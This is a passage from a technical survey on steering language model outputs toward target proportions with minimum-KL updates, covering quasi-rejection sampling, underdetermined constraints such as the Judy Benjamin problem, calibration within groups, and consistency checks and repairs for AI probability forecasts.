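A larger $\beta$ brings the kept texts closer to the target but discards more drafts. The user can estimate the remaining distance from the target for any $\beta$, which is an advantage over many other sampling methods.

Eikema and colleagues applied this to writing only about scientists, half of them women. The trained model alone produced 69.0% scientists and 27.3% women. Keeping one draft in ten gave 99.7% scientists and 44.8% women, and keeping one in 1,000 gave 99.8% and 49.5%. The target distribution was therefore close to correct, and most of the error came from the trained model.

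The strictest setting is less impressive when compared with simply filtering the original model's output. In the original biography model, 1.8% of texts were about scientists and 0.14% were about women scientists. Keeping every text about a woman scientist, one in twelve of those about male scientists, and nothing else would give the exact distribution without training, and would take about 360 drafts per text kept. Training is worthwhile when an approximate result is good enough, or when the feature is much rarer. For example, "Wikileaks" appears in roughly one GPT-2 text in 10,000, and the trained model reached a close match with far fewer discarded drafts than filtering the original.

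For requirements on every text, Kim and colleagues use the Pythagorean identity to show what training contributes. If $g$ is the exact target, $a'$ the trained model, $g'$ what remains after discarding its failures and $R$ the share of drafts kept, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, a') = \mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, g') - \ln R$$

The trained model's divergence from the target thus has two parts, one reflecting the distortion that remains after filtering and the other reflecting the drafts that filtering discards. Reducing the total divergence lowers the maximum size of each part.

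A later experiment with "amazing", from *disco* (Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman, 2023), shows the two parts. The paper presents an open-source Python toolkit for the whole procedure. The user states the features and their required averages, tunes a model towards the resulting target and, if necessary, applies quasi-rejection sampling. After tuning, 57% of GPT-2's texts contained the word, and the divergence from the target was 1.47. By the identity, discarding only the texts without the word would have reduced the divergence to 0.91. Quasi-rejection sampling also removes some of the texts that the tuned model produces too often. It cut the divergence to 0.08, with the word in every text, but kept only a tenth of the drafts.

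The toolkit also handles models that respond to prompts, fitting one set of exponents for all prompts. A constraint on an average therefore holds across the whole collection of prompts but can fail for any single one.

### Constrained generation in 2025 and 2026

*Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (Smith, Diamant and Trippe, 2025) starts from the same minimum-KL problem and gives two ways to train towards its solution. CGM-reward estimates the exponents as GDC does, then treats $\lambda f(y)$ as a reward and penalises KL divergence from the original model. Ordinary reward training with a KL penalty also leads to an exponential tilt, but the developer sets its strength directly instead of deriving it from a required average. CGM-relax minimises the squared distance between the model's averages and their targets, plus a small multiple of the KL divergence, without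 estimating the exponents.

They tried both on Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, which wrote children's stories about people in various jobs. Only 18% of its stories about lawyers had a female lawyer. The easiest remedy, asking the model to write about men and women with equal probability, helped but left a clear imbalance. Across eight jobs, each with a 50/50 constraint, GDC's training method reduced the imbalance by about 81%. CGM-reward did slightly better at the same distance from the original model, and CGM-relax achieved a 94% reduction by moving the model further from the original. Most of the 2020 shortfall was therefore avoidable, at least for a feature as visible as gender.

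The constraint scores a female character as 1, a male one as −1 and an unclear one as 0, and requires an average of zero. A model could therefore satisfy it by giving characters names that the labelling program can't classify. The reported imbalance leaves out unclear cases, so it would not show this.

Having many constraints causes a different problem. Smith and colleagues simulated raising up to 1,000 independent features from 50% to 80% each. With more than about 30 features, estimating the exponents from 100,000 samples usually failed. Reweighting the samples can bring every feature to 80% only if some samples have at least 80% of the features, and with 50 features only about one sample in 84,000 does. CGM-relax still removed most of the error at 1,000 features, though it moved further from the original model than the exact solution would. Both methods worked less well for rarer outcomes.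 When the task was to halve an outcome's probability, they removed 80–90% of the error at a starting probability of 1%, but only about half at 0.1%.

Other recent methods use the same exponential form without anyone choosing a target. *PowerFlow* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to favour answers they already consider likely, which improves their mathematical reasoning. Long texts have tiny probabilities, so the naive version of this training shortens answers to almost nothing. The paper corrects this by multiplying each answer's weight by $e^{-\lambda |y|}$, where $|y|$ is its length, and proves that this is the minimum-KL update for a fixed average length. That average is whatever the training settles on, but the proof still guarantees that answers of equal length keep their order. *Length Value Model* (2026) tilts each token choice towards shorter answers. The user sets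 the exponent and accepts the average length that results.

Training a model to reproduce a tilt is still imprecise. In *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026), a model trained to apply tilts of different strengths on request achieved only 50–54% of the exact tilt's change, even at moderate strengths.

A constraint on some prompts also may not carry over to others. Smith and colleagues checked six jobs they had left out of the training. The imbalance fell significantly for four and grew for the other two.

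## What incomplete constraints leave undetermined

A constraint fixes one average but does not determine the rest of the distribution. The minimum-KL update still produces a single distribution, much of which can come from the original model.

### Two shares and their overlap

Suppose 2% of a model's biographies are about female scientists, 8% about other women, 45% about male scientists and 45% about other men. A user requires half of the biographies to be about women and half to be about scientists. If $x$ is the share about female scientists, other women and male scientists must each have a share of $0.5 - x$, and other men must have $x$. Any $x$ from 0 to 50% satisfies both constraints. More generally, if women have a share $w$ and scientists a share $s$, then

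$$\max(0,\ w + s - 1) \le x \le \min(w, s)$$

The minimum-KL update settles $x$ by preserving the old association. In the original model, the odds that a woman is a scientist are 2 to 8 and the odds for a man are even, so a woman's odds are a quarter of a man's. The update keeps that ratio:

$$\frac{x^2}{(0.5-x)^2} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.45}{0.08 \times 0.45} = \frac{1}{4}$$

This gives $x = 1/6$, so a third of the women and two-thirds of the men are scientists.

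| Female scientists | Women who are scientists | Men who are scientists | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.97 |
| 16.7% (minimum-KL) | 33% | 67% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 0.62 |
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 1.66 |

Removing the association entirely would add only 0.06 to the divergence, but the two constraints don't require it. Someone who checks only the totals will see 50% twice and may conclude that the model treats men and women alike.

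The starting distribution matters just as much when it looks neutral. *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a set of physics lectures by BenZvi, uses a well-known puzzle in which a third of kangaroos are left-handed and a third drink Foster's beer. The share that do both could be anything from zero to a third. Updating from a uniform distribution gives one-ninth, as if the two traits were independent. No one has observed that independence, which comes from the uniform starting distribution.

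The number of undetermined quantities grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 combinations, so specifying their joint distribution takes 1,023 numbers, and the ten overall shares provide only ten of them. Fixing the overlap of every pair would add 45 more.

### The Judy Benjamin problem

A constraint on shares within a group can unexpectedly change the probability of the whole group. Van Fraassen (1981), in *A Problem for Relative Information Minimizers in Probability Kinematics*, imagines Private Judy Benjamin lost during war games. The area has a Blue half, which belongs to her own army, and a Red half, and each half has a Headquarters area and a Second Company area. She thinks all four quarters are equally likely. Her headquarters then radios that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters area. The minimum-KL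 update gives Red Headquarters about 35% and Red Second Company 12%, and raises Blue from 50% to 53%, although the message was only about the two parts of Red.

Blue gains because the update counts the change inside Red in proportion to Red's total probability. Making Red a little less likely makes that change cheaper. Keeping Red at 50% would give a divergence of 0.0654, and lowering it to 46.7% gives 0.0633. If $a$ is the original distribution and $D$ is the KL divergence of the new proportions within Red from the old ones, then

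$$\frac{p(\text{Red})}{p(\text{Blue})} = \frac{a(\text{Red})}{a(\text{Blue})}\, e^{-D}$$

With odds of 3 to 1, $D$ is 0.131 and the odds of Red fall by a factor of 1.14.

The same thing happens when a user sets the share of women only among biographies that reveal a gender. Suppose 8% of a model's biographies are clearly about women, 72% are clearly about men and 20% are unclear. Requiring equal numbers of women and men gives 35.3% each and raises the unclear share to 29.4%. To keep the unclear share at 20%, the user has to add a second constraint, which gives 40% women and 40% men.

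Most people think Judy's probability of being in Blue territory should stay at 50%. Grove and Halpern (2013), in *Probability Update*, point out that the update would raise it whenever the odds are uneven. If Judy knew in advance that she would hear uneven odds, she would seem to have a reason to raise it before hearing them.

The best defence of the minimum-KL update comes from the philosopher Peter Williams, whose comments van Fraassen added in a footnote. Suppose headquarters had told Judy that if she is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters area. That rules out Red Second Company and leaves three equally likely quarters, so ordinary conditioning raises Blue to 2/3. A rule that kept Blue at 50% for all other odds would have to jump to 2/3 when the message became certain. The minimum-KL update approaches 2/3 smoothly, reaching 58% when the odds of Headquarters over Second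 Company within Red are 7 to 1.

Vasudevan (2020) offers another defence of the update in *Entropy and Insufficient Reason*, arguing that Judy is charitably assuming her informant left out nothing relevant. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* argues that critics of the update misapply independence assumptions.

Other critics keep the idea of a closest distribution but measure closeness differently. In *Learning From Conditionals*, Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad (2019) examine a family of measures that all agree with Jeffrey's rule wherever it applies. The table shows the results of applying four of them to Judy's problem and to the biographies.

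| Measure to minimise | Judy's probability of Blue | Women who are scientists |
|---|---|---|
| KL, original distribution first | 50.0% | 47% |
| Hellinger distance | 51.7% | 42% |
| KL, new distribution first (minimum-KL) | 53.3% | 33% |
| Chi-squared divergence | 55.6% | 22% |

The four measures differ by less than six points on Judy's problem but by 25 points on the biographies. They give identical results on single base rates, so a user who has tested an update only on those would not see these differences.

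Eva and colleagues prefer KL divergence with the original distribution as the first argument, because they argue it leads to the most accurate beliefs. *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (Douven and Romeijn, 2009) defends the intuitive answer using a version of Jeffrey's rule. But keeping the probability of the "if" part fixed is sometimes wrong too, so Eva and colleagues add a condition under which it can change. Someone who already thought C likely and then learns "if A, then C" should come to think A more likely.

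Günther and Trpin (2022) reply with a counterexample in *Bayesians Still Don't Learn from Conditionals*. Bob expects Laura to do a rain dance, and then hears that she will do one if it is sunny tomorrow. The added condition implies that Bob should become more confident of sunshine, which is absurd. No measure of distance seems to suit every case, because the right answer depends on facts that the constraint omits.

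### How the information was obtained

Grove and Halpern get the intuitive answer by conditioning rather than by minimising a distance. They treat the radio message as a fact about what headquarters believes. Judy starts with a uniform distribution over the probabilities that headquarters might give the four quarters, assumes that it would always send a message of this form, and trusts its judgment. Her probability of Blue then stays at 50% whatever odds she hears. They concede that other assumptions are possible, and that what counts as uniform depends on which quantities one uses to describe the beliefs.

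Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, use the Monty Hall puzzle to show that ordinary conditioning is right only if a person was equally likely to receive the information in every situation consistent with it. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. The contestant's door still has a probability of 1/3, although simply ruling out the open door would give 1/2. The host never opens the contestant's door or the one with the car, so his choice of door is also evidence about where the car is.

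The minimum-KL update has more trouble meeting this standard. Suppose a pollster thinks that home ownership and support for a party are unrelated, and gives a random voter a 25% probability of each of the four combinations. The pollster expects one of two equally likely reports, that both shares are 90% or that both are 10%. The update would give these results:

| | Owner, supporter | Owner only | Supporter only | Neither |
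|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shares 90% | 81% | 9% | 9% | 1% |
| Both shares 10% | 1% | 9% | 9% | 81% |
| Average | 41% | 9% | 9% | 41% |

The pollster's probabilities before the report should equal the average of their possible probabilities after it. That average contains a strong association, but the pollster started with none, so the update cannot be right for both reports.

Grünwald and Halpern prove that two possible reports about the shares of two overlapping groups always conflict in this way, unless imposing one of the shares in each report also produces the other. The biographies don't meet that exception, since raising the share of women to 50% brings the share of scientists to only 35%. A more useful exception covers averages observed over many independent outcomes, where the Gibbs conditioning principle applies.

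Whether an insurer should raise or lower an estimate can depend on the source of a new figure. Suppose it expects 1% of a branch's claims to be fraudulent and half of those frauds to involve new policies. An investigator then reports that three-quarters of the branch's frauds involve new policies. The minimum-KL update lowers the estimated fraud rate to 0.88%. But the estimate probably shouldn't change if the investigator sends such a report about every branch, and it should rise if the investigator reports only on branches with enough fraud to show a pattern.

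These objections apply to beliefs about the world. Grove and Halpern find it hard to justify treating information as an order to make one's beliefs fit a constraint. But someone who requires half of a model's biographies to be about women is giving an order, and the updated probabilities don't have to match any unknown facts. Whether the update is suitable then depends on whether the user wants to keep the old association. A pollster simulating real voters should take the objections seriously, because the update could misrepresent those voters.

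### Calibrated overall, wrong within groups

Overall calibration is an incomplete constraint. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of its answers to 100 mathematics questions and 100 history questions. If 70 of the mathematics answers and 90 of the history answers are right, the model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence is ten points too high in mathematics and ten points too low in history.

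In *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024) found that a model's calibration error on MMLU can be low for several subjects combined but higher for individual subjects. One model had an error of 0.02 across five subjects combined, but its error on virology alone was 250% higher. LLaMA-65B's error for all 57 subjects together was lower than its error for most of them separately. Some of that difference must be noise, because measured calibration error tends to be higher in small samples. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with larger samples on XNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, when they compared 150 combinations of language and genre.

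Their remedy is a second language model that estimates the right correction for a narrow set of questions, which they call a slice. It takes 20 unlabelled questions from the slice and predicts how often the main model is right when its confidence exceeds each of ten thresholds. To train the second model, they built 20,000 artificial slices by mixing subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history, and used labelled answers to compute the main model's actual accuracy above each threshold. The training penalised overestimates of accuracy five times as heavily as underestimates.

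The table gives the average ECE on 2,000 new slices. The last column uses each slice's true figures, which a real user would not have.

| Model and test | Uncorrected | One temperature for all slices | Temperature from 20 labels | Few-shot recalibration | True figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 Large, XNLI | 0.059 | 0.057 | 0.094 | 0.045 | 0.011 |
| PaLM 2 Large, MMLU | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.079 | 0.053 | 0.009 |
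| LLaMA-65B, MMLU | 0.109 | 0.099 | 0.120 | 0.074 | 0.016 |

Few-shot recalibration had the lowest error of the practical methods but left most of the error. Fitting a temperature to 20 labelled questions from the slice was worse than not recalibrating. Few-shot recalibration was more useful for deciding which answers to accept. When the goal was 90% accuracy among PaLM 2's accepted answers on MMLU, its threshold met the goal for 85% of slices, compared with 64% for a single curve fitted to all subjects. However, it accepted fewer of the correct answers, 80% instead of 88%.

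A new slice needs no labels, but training the second model requires many labelled questions sorted by subject. On ten XNLI domains left out of the training, the success rate for the same goal was 74%, compared with 63% for the single curve. Those domains used the same task as the training data, so an insurer could not assume that a recalibrator trained on exam questions would work on claims. The method also handles only questions with a single correct answer.

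Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group on a list, and the groups may overlap. A typical procedure finds a group and a range of probabilities where the predictions are wrong on average, shifts those predictions, and repeats until no large error remains. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (2024) uses multicalibration to adjust scores that estimate whether a response contains invented content, because a model can be more confident in some domains than in others and a single correction for all inputs can't account for this. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) applies it to confidence scores.

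Multicalibration needs labels from every group at every level of confidence. Measuring each frequency to within ten percentage points takes about 100 cases at each of ten levels, or 1,000 labelled cases per group. If a group makes up 2% of claims, an insurer checking for fraud would have to label about 50,000 randomly chosen claims to get 1,000 from that group. It can label far fewer by sampling more heavily from the small group, and this doesn't distort the fraud rates within the group if the insurer picks the group's claims at random.

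Even then, calibration holds only for the groups on the list. Suppose an insurer divides flagged claims by broker and by age of policy into four equal sets, and the model gives every claim a 50% probability of fraud. The true rates could be as follows:

| | New policy | Old policy | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | 70% | 30% | 50% |
| Broker B | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The model is calibrated for each broker and each type of policy, but it is off by 20 points on every claim. As with the female scientists, the totals don't determine the overlap. Adding the four combinations of broker and policy type to the list would reveal the error but require more labels.

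### Constraints measured with a biased classifier

A constraint on generated text usually relies on a classifier to label each text, and the classifier makes mistakes. Suppose 10% of a model's biographies are about women. The classifier labels 80% of these correctly, and it mislabels 2% of the biographies of men as being about women. It therefore labels 9.8% of all the biographies as being about women.

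If the user requires the reported share to be 50%, the minimum-KL update makes every text labelled "woman" about 5.1 times as likely and every other text 0.55 times as likely. Only 81.6% of the texts labelled "woman" are about women, as are 2.2% of the others, so the true share of texts about women after the update is 42%. To reach a true 50%, the user must set the reported share to about 60%.

This correction requires hand-checking a sample of texts with each label. The classifier's original error rates cannot replace this check, because the update changes them. After the update, the classifier recognises 97% of the women's biographies, because the ones it missed have become much rarer.

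That change can itself do harm. The women whom the classifier misses fall from 20% of all women in the biographies to under 3%. If the classifier misses women with unfamiliar names, for example, the update nearly removes them. Restoring them requires a better classifier or a separate constraint on those texts; correcting the target does not bring them back. Someone who trains a model on the classifier's labels should also check a new sample by hand after training, because training can produce new kinds of text that the classifier gets wrong.

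### Constraints that contradict each other

Sometimes no distribution satisfies all the constraints. Suppose a polling firm uses one survey's estimate that 40% of adults are graduates, and another's that 60% of younger adults and 20% of older adults are. If younger adults make up 30% of the population, the second survey implies that 32% of all adults are graduates. Adjusting the distribution to match each survey in turn never converges, and the result matches whichever survey was applied last.

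Zhao proves a related result about people who receive statements one at a time. When the statements shift beliefs in opposite directions, the most recent one has too much influence, though hearing them repeatedly can reduce this bias. Repetition cannot help the polling firm, because no distribution satisfies both surveys.

Contradictions are harder to notice with more attributes. If three attributes each appear in half of a model's texts, any one pair could be mutually exclusive, but all three pairs cannot be, because the shares would add up to 150%. Before fitting exponents, the user can check whether any solution exists with a linear program, a standard calculation for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of linear constraints allows.

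When the conflict is small, the ranges or penalties used for uncertain rates can absorb it. Suppose the survey total of 40% has a standard error of two points and the implied total of 32% has a standard error of one. The eight-point difference is then more than three times what chance would typically produce, so the surveys probably define "graduate" differently or cover different populations. Weighting each figure by its precision would give 33.6%, but the firm should find out the reason for the difference before averaging them.

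### Bounds, missing constraints and sensitivity

A user who needs a quantity that the constraints don't fix should report its bounds next to the estimate. For the biographies, the user would report that the share of female scientists could be anywhere from 0 to 50%, and that the 16.7% estimate depends on the original model. A linear program gives such bounds for larger problems too. Eva and colleagues mention that the philosopher Huisman recommends something similar for Judy, that she adopt indeterminate probabilities instead of a single number.

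Bounds this wide are a good reason to look for the missing constraint, even an approximate one. If reliable figures put women at 35–50% of scientists, and scientists are half of the biographies, then female scientists must make up between 17.5% and 25% of the biographies. The minimum-KL estimate then rises from 16.7% to 17.5%, the nearest permitted value. Each extra constraint needs its own data, so it is usually best to add only the overlaps that matter for the task.

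Where the data don't exist, the user can test how much the answer depends on the choices behind it. For the biographies, the share of women who are scientists ranges from 22% to 47% depending on the measure of distance. With the minimum-KL update, it ranges from 24% to 44% as the target for scientists varies from 40% to 60%. Bickel extends the update to uncertain constraints, so a user can assign a probability to each plausible version of a constraint instead of picking one. If the decision changes within the plausible range, labelling a few hundred cases from the overlap will help more than refining the update.

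## Making related probabilities consistent with one another

Some constraints are laws of probability, so they don't depend on surveys or records. The probabilities of an event and its negation must sum to 100%, and an event can't be more likely than something it implies. Suppose a model gives a hostile takeover bid a 30% chance of succeeding and, in a separate conversation, an 80% chance of failing. These sum to 110%, so the user can tell that at least one number is wrong before the outcome of the bid is known.

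### Scoring a violation

One score is the distance from the model's forecasts to the nearest consistent ones. If the bid succeeds with probability $p$, it fails with probability $1-p$, so least squares minimises

$$(p-0.3)^2 + (1-p-0.8)^2$$

If a model gives a 30% chance of success and an 80% chance of failure, the second estimate implies a 20% chance of success. The best $p$ for success is halfway between 20% and 30%, which gives 25% for success and 75% for failure.

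Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure inconsistency by the profit of an imaginary trader. The trader bets in a market whose opening prices are the model's probabilities. Moving an event's price from $p_0$ to $p'$ earns the trader $\ln(p'/p_0)$ if the event happens and $\ln\frac{1-p'}{1-p_0}$ if it doesn't. The score is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

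For the takeover bid, the trader moves the prices to 24.7% and 75.3%. If the bid succeeds, the trader loses 0.1960 on the first price and gains 0.2095 on the second. If it fails, the trader gains 0.0735 on the first and loses 0.0600 on the second, so the profit is 0.0135 either way. The new price of 24.7% is the average of 30% and 20% in log-odds, which makes this repair a minimum-KL update. The profit equals the total KL divergence from the original forecasts.

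An error of the same size gives the trader a larger profit when the forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. For example, forecasts for an event and its negation should sum to 100%. Forecasts of 50% and 60% are ten points too high in total and give a profit of 0.010, while forecasts of 89% and 1% are ten points too low and give a profit of 0.057.

### Testing models with related questions

A tester asks each related question in a separate conversation so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) found that early models' judgments often broke the laws of probability in the same systematic ways that people's do.

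Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 based on news articles, all resolved by August 2024. They used GPT-4o to turn these into sets of questions related by ten laws, and most of the models they tested answered 5,000 sets. A set failed if the trader's profit was at least 0.01. The table shows five of the laws, with failure rates for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on the forecasting-site questions. The correlations are between forecasters' violations and their Brier scores, so a positive value means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

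| Law | o1-mini's failures | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and not-$A$ sum to 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| If $A$ implies $B$, then $P(A) \le P(B)$ | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| $P(A \text{ and } B)$ fits $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| $P(A)\,P(B \mid A) = P(A \text{ and } B)$ | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Conditional forecasts average to $P(A)$ | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |

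Only some of the consistency tests predicted accuracy well, and the best one involved a conditional probability. Part of the correlation arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But errors on the MMLU exam correlated with the Brier score at only 0.55 and 0.38, so the conditional test added information about accuracy beyond what general ability provides.

Newer models do much better on the law in the last row, known as the law of total probability. If exactly one of the conditions $B_1, B_2, \dots$ must hold, then

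$$P(A) = \sum_k P(A \mid B_k)\,P(B_k)$$

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, October 2026) tested seven models on short sets of records, such as a news source's past reports. The models had to infer an unstated condition, such as whether the source was careful or careless. Separate prompts asked for the probability of an event, $P(A)$, the probability of each condition, $P(B_k)$, and the probability of the event under each condition, $P(A \mid B_k)$. The direct answer for $P(A)$ differed from the value calculated from the other answers, $\sum_k P(A \mid B_k)P(B_k)$, by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, the gap was 0.37 in log-odds, or about nine percentage points for a probability near 50%.

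Some inconsistency is random variation between answers. Potash asked some questions in three wordings to separate this variation from inconsistency that persists. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, so averaging several answers would reduce it. Much more of Gemini's gap persisted across wordings. Longer reasoning was not associated with greater consistency.

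Asking a model about related outcomes together may also help. Yang and colleagues found that most models did very well on tests of mutually exclusive outcomes and chains of implications within a single forecasting event.

### Logical rules for token probabilities

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, test base models using token probabilities, without asking the models to state probabilities. They treat "'dog' is a valid next word after 'A Golden Retriever is a'" as a true-or-false statement. A valid word can have a low token probability because many other words also fit, so they multiply the word's odds by the effective number of plausible next words. They then calculate the probability that a logical rule holds, treating the statements as independent, and compare it with a baseline in which every statement has a 50% chance of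 being true.

Under the negation rule, "dog" should be valid after exactly one of "A Golden Retriever is a" and "A Golden Retriever is not a". If its adjusted probabilities are $a$ and $b$, the rule holds with probability

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

This exceeds the 50% baseline only if one probability is above 50% and the other is below. Twelve models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, beat the baseline on only 16–23% of the negation examples and on 9–32% of the examples where a place can't be in two countries.

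Larger models did worse on some rules. On examples such as "if a Golden Retriever is a dog, it is also a mammal", the share on which Gemma models beat the baseline fell from 80% for the smallest model to 45% for the largest. Richardson and colleagues warn against concluding that larger models reason worse. "Dog" is a more natural next word than "mammal", and a model that gives both words an adjusted probability of 10% passes easily even if it has learned neither fact. The test shows patterns in what models write, but it is a poor guide to whether the probabilities they state are consistent.

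### Repairing the forecasts

For laws about sums and implications, least squares never increases the total squared error over the related questions. Replacing 30% and 80% with 25% and 75%, for example, lowers the sum of the two squared errors by 0.005, whether the bid succeeds or fails. The trader's repair lowers the total log loss by 0.0135, which equals the trader's profit.

The guarantee doesn't apply to each forecast separately. If the bid's true chance was 30%, the repair makes that correct forecast wrong while halving the error in the other. A user who knows that one kind of question gets more reliable answers can give those answers more weight. With four times the weight on the 30% forecast, the repair gives 28% and 72%.

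*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to repair inconsistent forecasts on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. GPT-5.1 made the forecasts using web search, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote roughly six related questions for each original one. The sum of GPT-5.1's probabilities for an event and its negation differed from 100% by a root mean square of 22 percentage points, and the sum for several mutually exclusive outcomes differed by 47.

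The main alternative to least squares was a reconciler, a small Qwen model that took GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for all the related questions as input. Its training rewarded accuracy on resolved questions, penalised inconsistency and discouraged large changes to the forecasts. The table shows the change from the original forecasts, with accuracy measured only on the original questions.

| Repair | Brier score | Violations in sums | Violations in order |
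|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 asked to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Trained reconciler | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Reconciler without the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Reconciler without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |

Consistency seems to have contributed little to accuracy. The reconciler was just as accurate without the consistency penalty, but it lost most of its advantage without access to the reasoning. Averaging ten runs was not significantly less accurate than the reconciler and requires no training. Averaging also cut the squared error by 76% for negations but only 21% for sets of exclusive outcomes, which suggests that random variation caused most of the error in the first case and about a quarter in the second.

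Paleka and colleagues got a similar result applying the trader's repair to GPT-4o-mini. The forecasts became more consistent with the laws used in the repair, but not reliably with other laws, and accuracy didn't reliably improve. Repairing questions in pairs can also leave inconsistencies. If three wordings of a question get 50%, 60% and 70%, averaging the first with the second and the second with the third gives about 55% and 65%, which still differ.

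### Consistent but wrong

A model that answers 50% to every question satisfies the negation law and the law of total probability, but its answers are uninformative. Real models can also be consistent and wrong. In Potash's tests, even when GPT-6.1 Sol's direct and calculated answers nearly agreed, its direct answers were off by an average of 0.25 in log-odds, or about six percentage points near 50%. Larger inconsistencies tended to accompany larger errors in all seven models, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. An inconsistency is therefore a useful warning of error, but consistency is much weaker evidence that a forecast is right.

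A known base rate supplies information that the laws of probability can't. Suppose a model gives each of 100 takeover bids a 25% chance of success and a 75% chance of failure, but records show that 40% of comparable bids succeed. The two probabilities for each bid are consistent because they sum to 100%, but the success forecasts are too low on average. Doubling the odds of success raises each 25% to 40% and lowers each 75% to 60%, which matches the base rate and keeps each sum at 100%.

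With more than two outcomes, correcting each probability separately can break the laws of probability again. If three candidates each have a one-in-three chance of winning, multiplying their log-odds by 1.73 lowers each chance to 23%, for a total of 69%. When Yuan and colleagues tried this on GPT-5.1's forecasts, it increased the violations in sums by 28% and worsened the Brier score by 1.7%. The safer approach is to impose the base rate and the laws together, with a minimum-KL update of the probabilities of all possible combinations of outcomes.

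### AI forecasting in late 2026

On standard questions, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as top human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The report suggests that AI may have an advantage on questions about public datasets, because answering them depends on looking up data and establishing base rates.

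*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. It also asks whether the systems are just copying market prices. The age of the human forecasts is a weakness, as the institute acknowledges, but a contest with current human forecasters gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals' lead was 20 points.

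It is less clear how well models answer conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions in a test about a year earlier. Experts at the institute thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters on such questions in November 2026.

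### Events that have never happened

No one can check the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe against a frequency, and calibrators trained on resolved questions have no similar cases to learn from. Leading models research and forecast such events every week for the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the median forecasts of four models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, for a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population.

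| Deadline | Caused by AI | Any cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% |
| 2050 | 6% | 8.5% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 19% |

These forecasts pass two obvious consistency tests: the risk never falls as the deadline moves later, and the risk from AI never exceeds the total. But the probabilities a panel of experts gave for AI-caused catastrophe (0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100) would also pass both tests.

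Splitting the forecasts by period gives a reader more to check. The AI column implies an annual risk of about 0.14% between late 2027 and the end of 2030, 0.29% from then until 2050, and 0.14% for the rest of the century. The risk could peak in the middle period, but a forecaster should be able to explain why.

The conditional forecasts can also be tested for consistency. Conditional on faster-than-expected AI progress (the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast), the models' estimates of the risk by 2030 rose by a median factor of 1.42. If that factor were the average over the faster half of possible outcomes, the slower half would have to average 0.58 times the original risk.

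Consistency tests should use each model's own forecasts, because medians across models can be inconsistent even when every model is consistent. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will occur, and three models give them probabilities of 60, 30 and 10%; 10, 60 and 30%; and 30, 10 and 60%. The median for each outcome is 30%, so the medians sum to 90% instead of 100%.

Agreement between models is also weak evidence of accuracy. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question. Kauk thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, including published surveys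 of experts, so they may all share the same error.

Forecasts of AI progress are a more direct check because many of them resolve within months. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. One such miss could be bad luck, but repeated errors in the same direction are a reason to doubt any catastrophe forecast that depends on how fast AI improves.

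## Getting outputs in stated proportions without retraining

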